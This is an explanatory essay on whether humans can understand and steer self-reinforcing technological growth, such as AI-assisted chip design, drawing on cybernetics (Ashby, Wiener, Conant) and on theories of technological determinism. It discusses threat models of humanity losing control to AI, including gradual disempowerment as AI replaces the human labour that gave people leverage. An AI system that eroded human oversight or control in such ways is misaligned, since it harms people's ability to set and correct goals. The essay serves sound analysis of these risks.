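# Whether humans can understand and steer a self-expanding technological process once it is underway

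## What a self-expanding process is, and what steering one would require

A self-expanding process is one whose output increases its own capacity to produce more. Machine tools that cut the parts for better machine tools are an old example, and computers that run the software used to design the next computers are a newer one. Steering such a process would mean changing its direction or speed to serve goals that people have set and can revise. People have worried for decades that they might not be able to understand such a process, or act on it in time, once it is underway. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress so rapid that human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". In 1965 I. J. Good, another mathematician, argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing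 machines, so each generation could build a superior successor.

Computer chips are a small example. Engineers can spend weeks or months on a chip's layout, placing every block of circuitry on the silicon under many constraints at once. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes an AI system that places components one at a time on an empty grid and is rewarded for the quality of the finished layout. The system practises on blocks from earlier generations of Google's AI processor, then lays out blocks for the next generation in hours, and the new processors let Google train larger AI models. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar claim for Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom and took from design to production in nine months with help from its own models. In August OpenAI added that its newer models were helping to optimise and program the chip faster.

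These are the companies' own accounts, and people are still part of the loop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, human engineers define the architecture and make the basic decisions about what a chip does, although Architect Labs claimed in late August to have produced a design almost entirely with AI. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes the same loop at Nvidia, which trains its design systems on its own processors, and warns that helping a junior engineer is a long way from designing a whole processor.

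### Feedback and three properties of growth

Engineers call this kind of loop positive feedback. "Positive" means that a change sets off more change in the same direction, not that the change is good. Negative feedback counteracts a change. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) gives standard examples of both. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, called cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, the art of "steermanship". His example of negative feedback is a water bath with a thermostat that keeps it between 36 and 37 °C even when people drop cold objects in. His example of positive feedback is life. Some carbon compounds reproduce themselves, so one occurrence makes others more likely, and a lifeless planet with the right ingredients stays lifeless only until such a compound first forms by accident. Most real processes contain both kinds of feedback.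 For example, better chips speed up chip design, while heat, cost and a shortage of engineers slow it down.

Discussions of runaway technology often conflate growth that is fast, growth that accelerates and growth that nobody directs. A factory that ships a million chips every week adds to the world's stock quickly, but without any feedback. Growth accelerates, as the term is used here, when its doubling time shrinks, for example from twelve months to six and then to three. Feedback alone does not guarantee this. Savings at a fixed interest rate earn interest on past interest, yet the tenth doubling takes as long as the first. Whether a technology's growth accelerates depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which economists summarize in a single number, r.

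Whether growth is directed is a separate question from how fast it is or whether it is accelerating. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both directed and undirected growth. The Apollo programme moved fast, employed up to 400,000 people and had a destination chosen by a government. Mathematics has grown for centuries towards a goal that no one explicitly set. The chip industry is an intermediate case, because each firm plans its own next product but no one plans the industry as a whole. These distinctions matter because each property causes a different problem. Fast growth requires a quick response, accelerating growth can outrun a response that was quick enough last year, and undirected growth may leave no one responsible for responding.

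### What there is to understand

"Understanding" can mean knowing how something works, predicting where it will go, or knowing its current state. Each can apply to the machines, the growth process or the society around them, which makes nine different pieces of knowledge.

| | How it works | Where it will go | What state it is in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machines | Why a layout program puts a block where it does | What the next version will be able to do | What the version in use can do |
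| The growth process | How much one generation of chips speeds up work on the next | How long the next doubling will take | How much of the design work machines do today |
| The society around it | How firms, states and markets react to new machines | Which laws, jobs and rivalries will follow | Who uses the machines, and for what |

It is possible to have one of these without the others. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere but cannot forecast the weather on a given day three months away. A cyclist, one of Ashby's examples of a regulator, stays upright by constantly reacting to the angle of the bicycle, but very few cyclists could explain the mechanics. Nvidia's engineers can measure that an AI-designed circuit beats the usual one even when, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, they would not have considered the solution themselves. In those cases, they lack an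 explanation of how the AI achieved the improvement.

Society is probably the hardest of the objects to study because, as Ashby said of complex systems in general, changing one factor changes many others. Varying one thing at a time therefore doesn't work. He also noted that a good regulator can make the present state hard to know, because it stops disturbances from reaching whatever it protects. In a room with a really good air conditioner and the blinds down, nobody can tell what the weather is like outside. Stability is therefore poor evidence that a process is exerting little pressure. To judge that pressure, people have to look at how hard the regulator is working.

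### What it takes to be in control

Chin and colleagues complain that writers on "loss of control" to AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not foregone conclusions, or, in their shorthand, to "set and get goals". By this definition, nobody gains control by aiming to travel faster than light, which is impossible, or to win a fair lottery, which nobody can do reliably. Humanity doesn't control the sunrise either, because it will happen anyway.

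This definition treats a goal as a desired state of the world, so control is about getting what one wants rather than commanding a particular machine. Either can happen without the other. A firm might direct every design tool it owns and still dislike where the industry ends up, and people might keep a reliable food supply without being able to direct the machines that help provide it. One weakness of the definition is that Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether control had been lost.

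They list four requirements.

- **Goal-setting.** Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and also to change or drop them when they fail or stop being worth having. A body that can only pursue its original aim has lost part of its control, however efficient it is.
- **A control loop.** Something has to sense the state of the world, decide what to do and intervene, over and over. A thermostat that holds an office within two degrees of 20 °C is the simplest case. The deciding part also needs a good model of what it acts on, a claim that Ashby and Roger Conant turned into a theorem in 1970.
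- **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever the world throws at it. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails here, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Capacity that nobody uses does not count: a powerful heater that its owners never let run at full power is, for this purpose, a weak one.
- **Aligned subsystems.** The parts must pull the same way as the whole wherever their work meets. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time. It has no stake in whether they also want to learn the guitar.

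The last two requirements are in tension. A driver with wide discretion can cope with more closed roads but also has more ways to act against the company. Tight rules reduce that risk but also rule out some of the responses the company hired a person to provide. Chin and colleagues conclude that absolute control does not exist, and that a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock but not each sheep.

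Some social theorists reject the idea of control altogether. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that political systems and public debate reproduce themselves by their own internal logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never command them. These theorists recommend watching how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it instead. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to what they mean by control, as when the delivery company sets a bonus and lets the drivers choose how to earn it. Their answer resolves much of the disagreement over words, but their definition of control also requires reliable results, and it remains an open question whether shaping conditions can produce those in a whole society.

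### Humanity as a special case

Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. Companies and states, by contrast, have someone in charge, or at least a procedure for deciding who is. Humanity's goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions through markets, culture and the competition of ideas. Humanity could therefore lose control without any single dramatic failure, as individuals and firms hand over one task after another for sensible local reasons and together produce a future that no one chose.

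Capacity at this scale has come from many institutions that work in different ways and whose failures have unrelated causes. Chin and colleagues worry that this variety is shrinking. They cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. If many organisations rely on a few similar models, their mistakes are more likely to coincide.

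A loop can still form without a world government. In Chin and colleagues' example, scientists sensed that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the bans worked well enough for the layer to begin a gradual recovery. This is evidence that such a loop is possible, but it is weaker evidence about self-expanding processes, because making chlorofluorocarbons did not speed up their further production, so a slow loop could still work. Chin and colleagues defend slowness at this scale because they think humanity should take its time over changing its goals. That seems right for goals, but slowness is more worrying in sensing and intervening, because the problem grows during the delay.

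### Ashby's law

Of the four requirements, only variety has an exact theory behind it. Ashby presents it as a game between two players, D (for disturbance) and R (for regulator). D picks a row of the table below, then R sees the choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column cross, and R wants it to be *a*.

| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
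| Disturbance 1 | b | **a** | c |
| Disturbance 2 | **a** | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | **a** |

With three responses, R always wins by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R cannot win against disturbance 3, which then yields *b* or *c*. If R has only α, D alone determines the outcome.

The general rule applies to any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice. To keep the outcome constant, R has to move to a fresh column for every new row, and sooner or later the columns run out. With *r* disturbances and *c* responses, therefore, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes, however cleverly R plays. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the same rule becomes a subtraction:

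V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety, and Ashby's slogan for it was that "variety can destroy variety".

Passive protection reduces the need for responses, and Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* subtracts a further term, K, for whatever a buffer absorbs. A tortoise's shell handles many bites and blows without any response from the tortoise, whereas a fencer without armour needs a parry for each thrust. One response can also handle several disturbances, so the number of responses needed depends on how many disturbances require different treatment. Ashby imagines a butler who must offer a drink to one of three possible guests, with whisky, gin and sherry in the cellar. Sherry suits two of the guests and gin suits the third, so two bottles are enough.

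R still has to know D's move to succeed in the game, just as the butler has to see who is at the door. Ashby shows that a regulator can never remove more disturbance than the information it can carry. In one of his exercises, an enemy army has ten divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. A general learns of them through ten signallers, who each work eight hours a day at 60 letters a minute and two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's manoeuvres can vary by ten million, so the general cannot fully counter the enemy even with a perfect plan for every manoeuvre. The general is limited by how much he can learn about the present state, and a better theory of warfare would not change that.

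Ashby's law is a theorem about what can fit in a table, so no experiment or invention will overturn it. Applying it to a society is harder because nobody has a complete list of the disturbances. Ashby tried once, writing that although people called Hitler's control of Germany total, the law limited his power to regulate it to that of one man. He added that the future would have to test the claim. An obvious reply is that rulers act through other people, who add to the variety of what they can observe and do. Alignment is therefore one of the requirements, since this added capacity is useful only if those people want roughly the same thing as the ruler. In a self-expanding process, new capabilities bring new kinds of trouble, so a set of responses that was once sufficient has to grow to remain so. The same capabilities may help enlarge that set. The law sets the minimum variety that regulators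 need, but whether their responses grow faster than the disturbances is an empirical question.

People hold five broad views on that question. Some think that technology follows its own course, whatever anyone intends. Others think that nobody can steer a process without first understanding it. A third group replies that people can correct errors as they appear, without foresight. A fourth thinks that the process must be slowed until safeguards catch up, and a fifth would let it run but change its direction by speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. These groups disagree about whether correction can keep up with growth, whether anyone can predict and measure the process well enough to act on it, and whether rivals can act together. People have little reason to ask for a slowdown if they are confident about correction, or to expect one if they doubt that rivals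 will cooperate.

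## The view that technology follows its own course

People who hold this view accept that humans invent every machine, sign every order and could in principle refuse. They claim that the reasons not to refuse come mostly from the technology already in place, so people with different values would end up doing much the same things. If they are right, humans can fail to steer the overall process even when every machine does exactly what its operator wants.

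### Ellul and the pull of efficiency

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, gave the classic statement of this view in *La Technique* (1954), translated as *The Technological Society*. *Confronting the Technological Society*, in The New Atlantis, explains that his term "technique" covers every method people have reasoned out for efficiency in any field, so an accounting procedure or a school examination counts as much as a lathe. Ellul listed self-augmentation among its traits, meaning that technical advances build on one another and multiply at a growing rate.

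A more efficient method puts pressure on everyone who uses the old one, and people who adopt it then rearrange their surroundings to suit it. Housing grew up around factories, for example, and planners later designed streets for the traffic of the crowded new cities. Ellul thought that technique spread so fast in nineteenth-century Europe partly because family and local community ties had weakened, leaving people free to move to the cities for work. Factories then weakened the same ties in other places, so the social change that helped technique grow was also one of its effects.

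The New Atlantis offers standardised testing in American schools as a modern example. Once the tests exist, teachers and pupils have good reason to work for high scores, while lawmakers, publishers, scoring companies and statisticians build their own work around the results. Test preparation can then fill the school day without anyone deciding that scores matter more than education.

Ellul's most contested claim is that technique is autonomous, meaning that it develops by its own laws and neither morality nor politics limits it. He argued that people in industry and the armed forces automated because they could, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. He accepted that people operate machines, build roads and print newspapers, but he thought they adapt to each technique even as they govern it, so controlling the parts gives them very little control over the whole.

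Jacques Ellul was less of a fatalist than his reputation suggests. He called *The Technological Society* an extrapolation that events might prove false, and wrote that it would hold only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". In later essays he proposed an "ethics of nonpower", under which people would agree not to do everything they are able to do. He did not make clear how a society would come to adopt such an ethics.

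### Haff's technosphere

Ellul argued from social history. Peter Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, looked for a firmer basis in how large systems of any kind hold together. Haff, a geologist with a doctorate in physics, treats power stations, banks, farms, governments, office memos and people as parts of one system, which he calls the technosphere. He says its function is to extract energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and use it to keep itself and its parts going. He then sets out six rules that govern how people relate to this system.

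| Rule | What Haff claims | His illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccessibility | A large system cannot act directly on one of its small parts | A hand that reaches for a single cell in a leaf picks up the whole leaf |
| Impotence | Most small parts cannot noticeably change the large system | A bureaucracy seldom changes a policy because one person complains |
| Control | Nobody can control a system that can behave in more ways than they can | A captain can command a naval ship only because engineers have simplified it |
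| Reciprocity | Things interact directly only with things of about their own size | People deal with phones, salesmen and utility bills, and never with the technosphere itself |
| Performance | Most parts must do some work that keeps the system going | People hold jobs, pay taxes and have children |
| Provision | The system must give its parts conditions in which they can work | A railway needs smooth track and greased bearings for its wagons |

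The rationale for the rule of impotence is that an organisation that changed course whenever one member did something unusual would change direction at random and soon stop working. It can survive only if it is somewhat insensitive to what individuals do. Haff allows exceptions where the parts of a system are so tightly linked that a local event can affect the whole. In 2003, for example, power lines in Ohio sagged into a tree, and about 50 million people lost electricity. He thinks Gandhi and Mandela had a similar effect in politics, although no leader can create such links on demand. The links form under pressure felt across the whole system, such as widespread repression.

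The rule of control restates Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs at least as many effective responses as there are kinds of disturbance. It can meet that condition by gaining responses or by facing fewer disturbances. Naval engineers reduce the disturbances by designing out as many unwanted behaviours as they can think of, and they give the captain a small number of controls. Nobody designed the technosphere, so nobody gave it a place from which to steer it. Haff (2023), in *Technosphere*, adds that the system has kept running worldwide for years while hardly anyone understood its dynamics. To him this suggests that it can behave in more ways than any would-be controller knows of or could regulate.

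Haff gives good reasons to think that nobody can direct the technosphere as a whole, but his rules don't settle whether people can keep a few important variables within bounds. Responses have to match disturbances one for one only when the controller insists on a single outcome and every disturbance needs its own response. Fewer may be enough if people can accept a range of results. Governments that banned chlorofluorocarbons did not need a response to everything the chemical industry could do, because they only wanted to protect the ozone layer.

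The rules of performance and provision explain why so few people leave technological society. Haff estimates that about 10 million people lived on Earth before technology, against 7.2 billion in 2014 and perhaps 10 billion in the future. At 10 billion, about 999 in every 1,000 people would owe their existence to technological systems. The Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, underlies about 40% of the protein people eat. A few people can become hermits, but billions can't because their food and water depend on fertiliser, machinery and long-distance transport. Haff concludes that people keep working because of an implicit threat of losing these necessities, as well as for wages and the pleasure some take in their jobs.

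That is a strong argument against shutting down the whole system but a much weaker one against changing its parts, because people who depend on a food supply do not depend on every current method of producing it.

The same two rules also create positive feedback. New products let people work in new ways, which yields more products, as when smartphones opened up a market for apps. By 2023 Haff saw a dilemma in this growth, because people need rising energy use to improve their lives and to prepare for pandemics and other disasters, but the side-effects may eventually spread faster than people can respond. He advises people to give up the idea of control and to compromise by supporting growth in energy use while focusing it on sectors such as medicine and carbon capture. But choosing which sectors grow, for the sake of human well-being, is a modest kind of steering.

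### Land and the shrinking time to decide

The British philosopher Nick Land argues in his 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* that the problem is mainly time. The essay is full of provocation, but its argument does not depend on it.

1. Commerce and industry form a positive feedback loop. Industry produces more to sell, and sales pay for more industry. Land thinks that this loop drives the modern world.
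2. The loop needs no goal beyond its own growth. People carry it along, but in his phrase mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".
3. As the loop speeds up, the time available for each decision shrinks. People overlook this because they assume that if there was once time to think, there always will be.
4. Institutions start a public debate only after a problem has become obvious. By then the process has moved on, and the debate begins "just in time to be too late".

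The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Land does not support with any measurement. It requires accelerating growth, which positive feedback alone does not guarantee. It also requires institutions whose speed stays roughly fixed, because a parliament or regulator that learned to act twice as fast would recover some of the lost time. Still, Land identifies a real blind spot, since public bodies often set their timetables by habit, and a consultation period that suited one decade could be far too long for the next.

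He has little interest in finding a way to slow or stop the process. Accelerationists, as he describes them, think that the only way out of it is to go further into it, and he predicts that by the time people define it as a problem and demand action, it will be too late. That attitude does not follow from the four steps. Someone who accepted all of them could just as well conclude that institutions should decide in advance what they will do.

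### Competition as the mechanism

Ellul, Haff and Land do not explain why no group declines a technology that does harm. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that the reason is ordinary competition for wealth and military power. Groups that take up useful technology, and organise themselves to exploit it, grow richer or stronger. The rest fall behind, and then they copy their rivals, come to depend on them or lose to them in war. Over a long enough period, the surviving societies are the ones that adopted the technology, whether or not anyone wanted it.

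Small advantages are enough to start this. Suppose two countries begin with equal economies. One accepts a technology and grows by 3% a year as a result, while the other rejects it and grows by 2%. After a century the first economy is about 2.7 times as large as the second. The second country is not poor, and its citizens may be content. Selection removes it only if the larger country can use its size to conquer or pressure it, or if its own people decide they want what the neighbours have. Dafoe accordingly qualified his claim. He thought that technological determinism, the doctrine that technology fixes the shape of society, is most plausible at large scales, and that researchers studying smaller settings can rightly find plenty of room for choice.

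Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, attach far fewer conditions to this view. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from running down into a valley. They argue that AI systems able to replace workers entirely will outcompete tools that merely assist them. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their interest in the conclusion is a reason to examine the evidence closely, though not to dismiss it.

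Simultaneous invention is part of that evidence. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Cases like these show that a field rarely depends on any one inventor. They are weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult could draw on the same published chemistry, and they do not show how people use an invention.

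Barnett and colleagues therefore turn to civilisations that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army, much as in Spain. The similarities are impressive, but the list is selective. They also include the wheel among the things that civilisations invented independently, and Mesoamerican craftsmen did put wheels on small clay figures, but the Aztecs relied on porters to carry goods. Terrain and a lack of draught animals probably explain this, which fits the claim that circumstances govern what people adopt better than the claim that everyone ends up with roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order.

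They also address the obvious counterexamples. The United States could restrict nuclear power, they argue, because coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price. Countries have left human cloning alone for only about one generation, and it would take decades or longer to give anyone an advantage. But people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming gains and has no substitute, they say. They cite nuclear weapons and strong encryption, which the US government classed as a munition in the 1990s before its controls collapsed within five years.

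The narrower claim is more plausible than the image of the stream. In making it, Barnett and colleagues also concede a good deal, because they accept that it may be possible to delay or regulate such technologies. A five-year delay might be all that matters to someone who fears that safeguards will arrive five years late.

Several replies criticize the essay's treatment of agency. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the essay rules out any change in how humanity acts as a group. Kulveit grants that humanity is not a well-coordinated agent at present, but thinks it has been moving towards acting more deliberately. In *Technocalvinism*, a post for the Cosmos Institute, Luke Drago answers that people have steered technology before and calls for an AI counterpart to renewable energy, meaning powerful AI that keeps people at the centre. The comparison is apt because it suggests that people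 can make a substitute where none exists, and by the essay's own reasoning, a technology is easy to restrain when it has a good substitute.

Readers can accept the essay's determinism without sharing its optimism. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that the essay supports its claim that automation will turn out well with only a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that its inevitability is what limits human agency.

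### When institutions no longer need people

Competition may also weaken people's control over their institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers. This gives ordinary people some power even where no constitution does, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI systems come to do the same work better or more cheaply, each firm and government has a reason to use them, and people gradually lose the power that came from being needed. This can happen without an AI rebellion or any single breakthrough.

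This argument shows that Haff's rules depend on an unstated condition. He holds that the technosphere must provide for people because they are parts it cannot do without. He also says that the system in effect discards those who no longer contribute, such as the sick and the homeless, unless something makes them serviceable again. The rule of provision therefore protects people only while the rule of performance applies to them. Full automation would remove that protection for nearly everyone at once.

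One reason for doubt is that rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they do not need. But pensioners also have votes, savings and families, so the example shows only that influence has sources other than being needed for work. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that these sources can erode too, for instance if the machines' owners use their wealth to shape the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a separate criticism, that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long stall would leave many jobs to humans and give institutions time to adapt.

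Unlike Barnett and colleagues, Kulveit and his co-authors think the outcome is still open. They recommend limiting the growth of AI's influence, strengthening people's influence and coordinating internationally, and they expect this to take substantial effort.

### Drift, and the society around the machine

Technology can seem to follow its own course when people have merely stopped paying attention. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner noted that people accepted the disruptions of modern technology as inevitable because no one asked whether there were alternatives. He called the result drift. Engineers and firms develop each device for some limited purpose, the effects combine in ways nobody intended, and no public body considers whether anyone wants the outcome.

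Winner compared technologies to legislation. A motorway or a power grid, like a statute, sets rules that people must live by for decades, but it is seldom debated as much beforehand. He was scathing about studies that carefully trace a technology's social effects and then leave "mankind" to decide whether they will be good or bad, when mankind has no institution for making that decision.

If Winner is right, the remedy is for people to argue about large technical systems before they build them, as they argue about laws. This would help where the cause is neglect. It would help much less where the cause is competition, as Dafoe describes, because a government can see exactly what a technology will do to its society and adopt it anyway for fear of a rival. One way to tell the two causes apart is to see whether the process slows after people notice a problem, which it should do if the cause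 is neglect but not if it is competition.

In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) respond to Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had warned in *Wired* magazine that self-replicating organisms, robots and tiny machines were carrying humanity into a new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". They argue that Joy could not find the brakes because he looked only at the technology. Courts, markets, professions and protest movements all reshape a technology as it spreads, and forecasters who extrapolate from the technology alone tend to leave them out.

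Their favourite example is nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted household uranium supplies and family rockets. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it ended up with about 100. Forecasters also expected the internet to free workers from the office and let them work for themselves. But the number of self-employed Americans outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first five-year fall since 1960.

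In the late 1990s, both supporters and opponents of genetically modified crops thought nothing could stop them. Then European regulators, Indian protesters and wary shoppers resisted them. Aventis had earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, but faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after traces of it turned up in other grain.

These cases show that forecasts based on a technology alone often fail, but not that society can hold a useful technology back for long. Brown and Duguid quote a supporter who declared food biotechnology dead, but farmers across the Americas now grow modified maize and soya on a vast scale, though Europe grows very little. Brown and Duguid also mocked natural language processing as always about to arrive, and chatbots have since made it work. A determinist who thinks in centuries, as Dafoe's argument requires, can regard a ten-year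 backlash as a short-term fluctuation.

Brown and Duguid argue that technology and society coevolve, each shaping the other. The computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee takes the idea further in *The Coevolution* (2020). He rejects the idea that engineers design technology from the top down, and compares them to a source of mutations. Engineers produce variants of existing software and machines, people keep the ones they find useful, and those change how people live and what they want next. On this account nobody has lost control of technology, because nobody ever had full control of it. This doesn't settle whether people can steer technology, since they can still lose the partial influence they have. Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The Technosphere in Earth system analysis*, want to build coevolution into models of the whole planet, hoping to find paths to sustainable development.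 Haff replies to critics of his physical approach that ideals cannot widen the limits set by physical necessity.

### Which claims could turn out to be false

One early reviewer complained that nobody could falsify Ellul's thesis, because it was largely true by definition. The book gives some grounds for this complaint, since Ellul treats factory discipline as a product of technique, but also apparent escapes from technique such as jazz, professional sport and Montessori schools. If submission and escape both confirm a theory, no observation can count against it. Land protects his view in a similar way by defining capital as whatever feeds acceleration, which makes an anti-capitalist acceleration impossible by definition. Haff's later rule of agency, that every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, is also hard to test. Systems that failed to secure energy are no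 longer around to study, so the survivors would look purposeful whether or not they had a purpose.

The claims made by critics of this view can also be hard to test. A believer in coevolution can say that a technology shaped society if it spreads, and that society shaped the technology if it stalls. The idea becomes informative only when someone specifies which influence will be stronger and under what conditions. Other claims in this debate can be tested against evidence.

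| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Competition weeds out groups that decline useful technology | Such groups prosper for generations beside strong rivals, without copying them |
| Nobody can forgo a technology that brings quick, overwhelming advantages | Several capable states go without one for a period that the claimant named in advance |
| Institutions neglect people whom they no longer need | Governments that live on machine output stay as responsive as those that live on taxes from wages |
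| Time to decide is shrinking | Institutions come to respond faster, relative to the speed of the changes they face |

The words "named in advance" matter in the second row because Barnett and colleagues give no date by which the delayed technology must arrive. Without a date, they can count any success at restraint as a postponement.

The historian Thomas Hughes studied electric power networks and other large systems, and his conclusion partly supports both sides. He argued that society has the greater influence while a system is young, but that the system's influence on society grows as it expands. He called this technological momentum. It comes from money already invested in equipment, the skills and careers of the people who run the system, and the other businesses that depend on it. In one of his cases, German chemists had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure using the Haber-Bosch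 process. After the First World War, their firm had costly plants and expert staff in need of new work, so it moved on to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. When the petrol could not compete with cheap oil, the firm, by then part of IG Farben, turned to the Nazi government for support.

Managers and engineers made each choice, but earlier choices had made some options cheap and others ruinously expensive. If Hughes is right, similar pressure will change a young system more than an old and large one, which historians can check by comparing cases. Steering would also be easiest early on, but that is when people know least about a technology's effects. The theorist David Collingridge later made this problem famous as a dilemma.

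## The view that understanding must come first

One response to Collingridge's dilemma is to try to learn about a technology's effects sooner. Scientists and engineers often call understanding the first step towards managing a process. They may mean that understanding is necessary for managing it, that understanding is sufficient, or only that it helps.

Familiar cases count against unqualified versions of the two stronger claims. Farmers improved cattle by selective breeding for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to within seconds but cannot prevent one. Defenders of the view can reply that breeders had many generations to find out what worked, and that people inside a process that keeps speeding up will not have that long.

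### Wiener's warning about time

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, gave the classic form of this reply in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

His counterexample was a program that played draughts. It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move, each with its own weight. From time to time it stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat their programmers. The programmers had chosen the factors but did not know which weights the program would settle on or what it would do with them.

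Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to comprehend any machine they can build, but he doubted that they would do so in time. If a machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, people can criticise it only after the damage is done. He concluded that understanding has to develop at the same pace as the machine's performance. This condition is demanding because the pace required depends on how fast the technology changes. A study that takes a year is quick enough for a technology that changes every decade but too slow for one that changes every few months, so people could understand more each year and still fall further behind.

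Wiener also distinguished two ways of losing control. A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he receives no signals from them about his body's position. Similarly, people may be able to switch a machine off but not know that they should. He imagined a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by bottles nobody wants, because the owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

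A monthly count of unsold bottles would have saved the factory owner, even if he did not know how his machines worked. The sorcerer's apprentice, another of Wiener's examples, can see the water rising as the enchanted broom fetches more, but he would have to search his master's library for the spell that stops it, and he might drown first. So "understanding" in Wiener's argument sometimes means knowing the present state, which can be easy, and sometimes means knowing how the thing works, which can take far longer.

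Wiener advised that if people cannot intervene once a machine has started, they should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want. A machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the country it was meant to defend. His advice suits a machine that someone designs for a task, but it is harder to apply to the growth of a whole technology, which may have no purpose that anyone could check in advance.

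### The good regulator theorem

Wiener argued from examples, but Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed a proof in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They illustrate the four parts of their set-up with an airport.

| Symbol | What it stands for | At an airport |
|---|---|---|
| D | Disturbances | Snow, changing demand, mechanical emergencies |
| S | States of the system to be regulated | Where the aircraft are and how much fuel they have |
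| R | Responses of the regulator | What happens in the control tower |
| Z | Outcomes, which S and R determine together | Everything that may happen, good or bad |

They measure success by how little the outcome varies, using a quantity called entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of each outcome, and the sum runs over all of them. If the same thing always happens, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit. The measure works even for outcomes that can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a net. But a constant result gets a perfect score even if it is a bad one, as with a heating system stuck at 60 °C.

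Suppose that half of all winter days are cold and half are mild. On a cold day the room is comfortable if the caretaker turns the heating on and chilly if he does not. On a mild day it is comfortable either way. If the caretaker tosses a coin on cold days, the room is comfortable 75% of the time, and the entropy of the room's state is about 0.81 bits. If he heats the room on every cold day, the entropy falls to zero. The proof generalises this example.

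1. Fix how often each state of the system occurs. A regulator is then a rule that gives the probability of each response in each state.
2. Suppose that the best possible regulator sometimes answers the same state with one response and sometimes with another, and that these lead to different outcomes.
3. Shift a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in probability. Entropy falls whenever this happens, so the regulator was not the best possible after all.
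4. In any given state, therefore, every response that the best regulator uses leads to the same outcome. If a boiler and an electric heater both make the room comfortable, dropping one of them changes nothing. Keep a single response for each state, and what remains is a function from states to responses.

The simplest of the best regulators therefore always responds to the same system state with the same action. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model of the system. They concluded that making a model, once considered optional, was necessary. The designer of an airport's control system could therefore start by building a model without fearing that the work would be wasted, and neuroscientists could conclude that a brain must model its surroundings to the extent that it regulates well.

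### Where the proof falls short of its title

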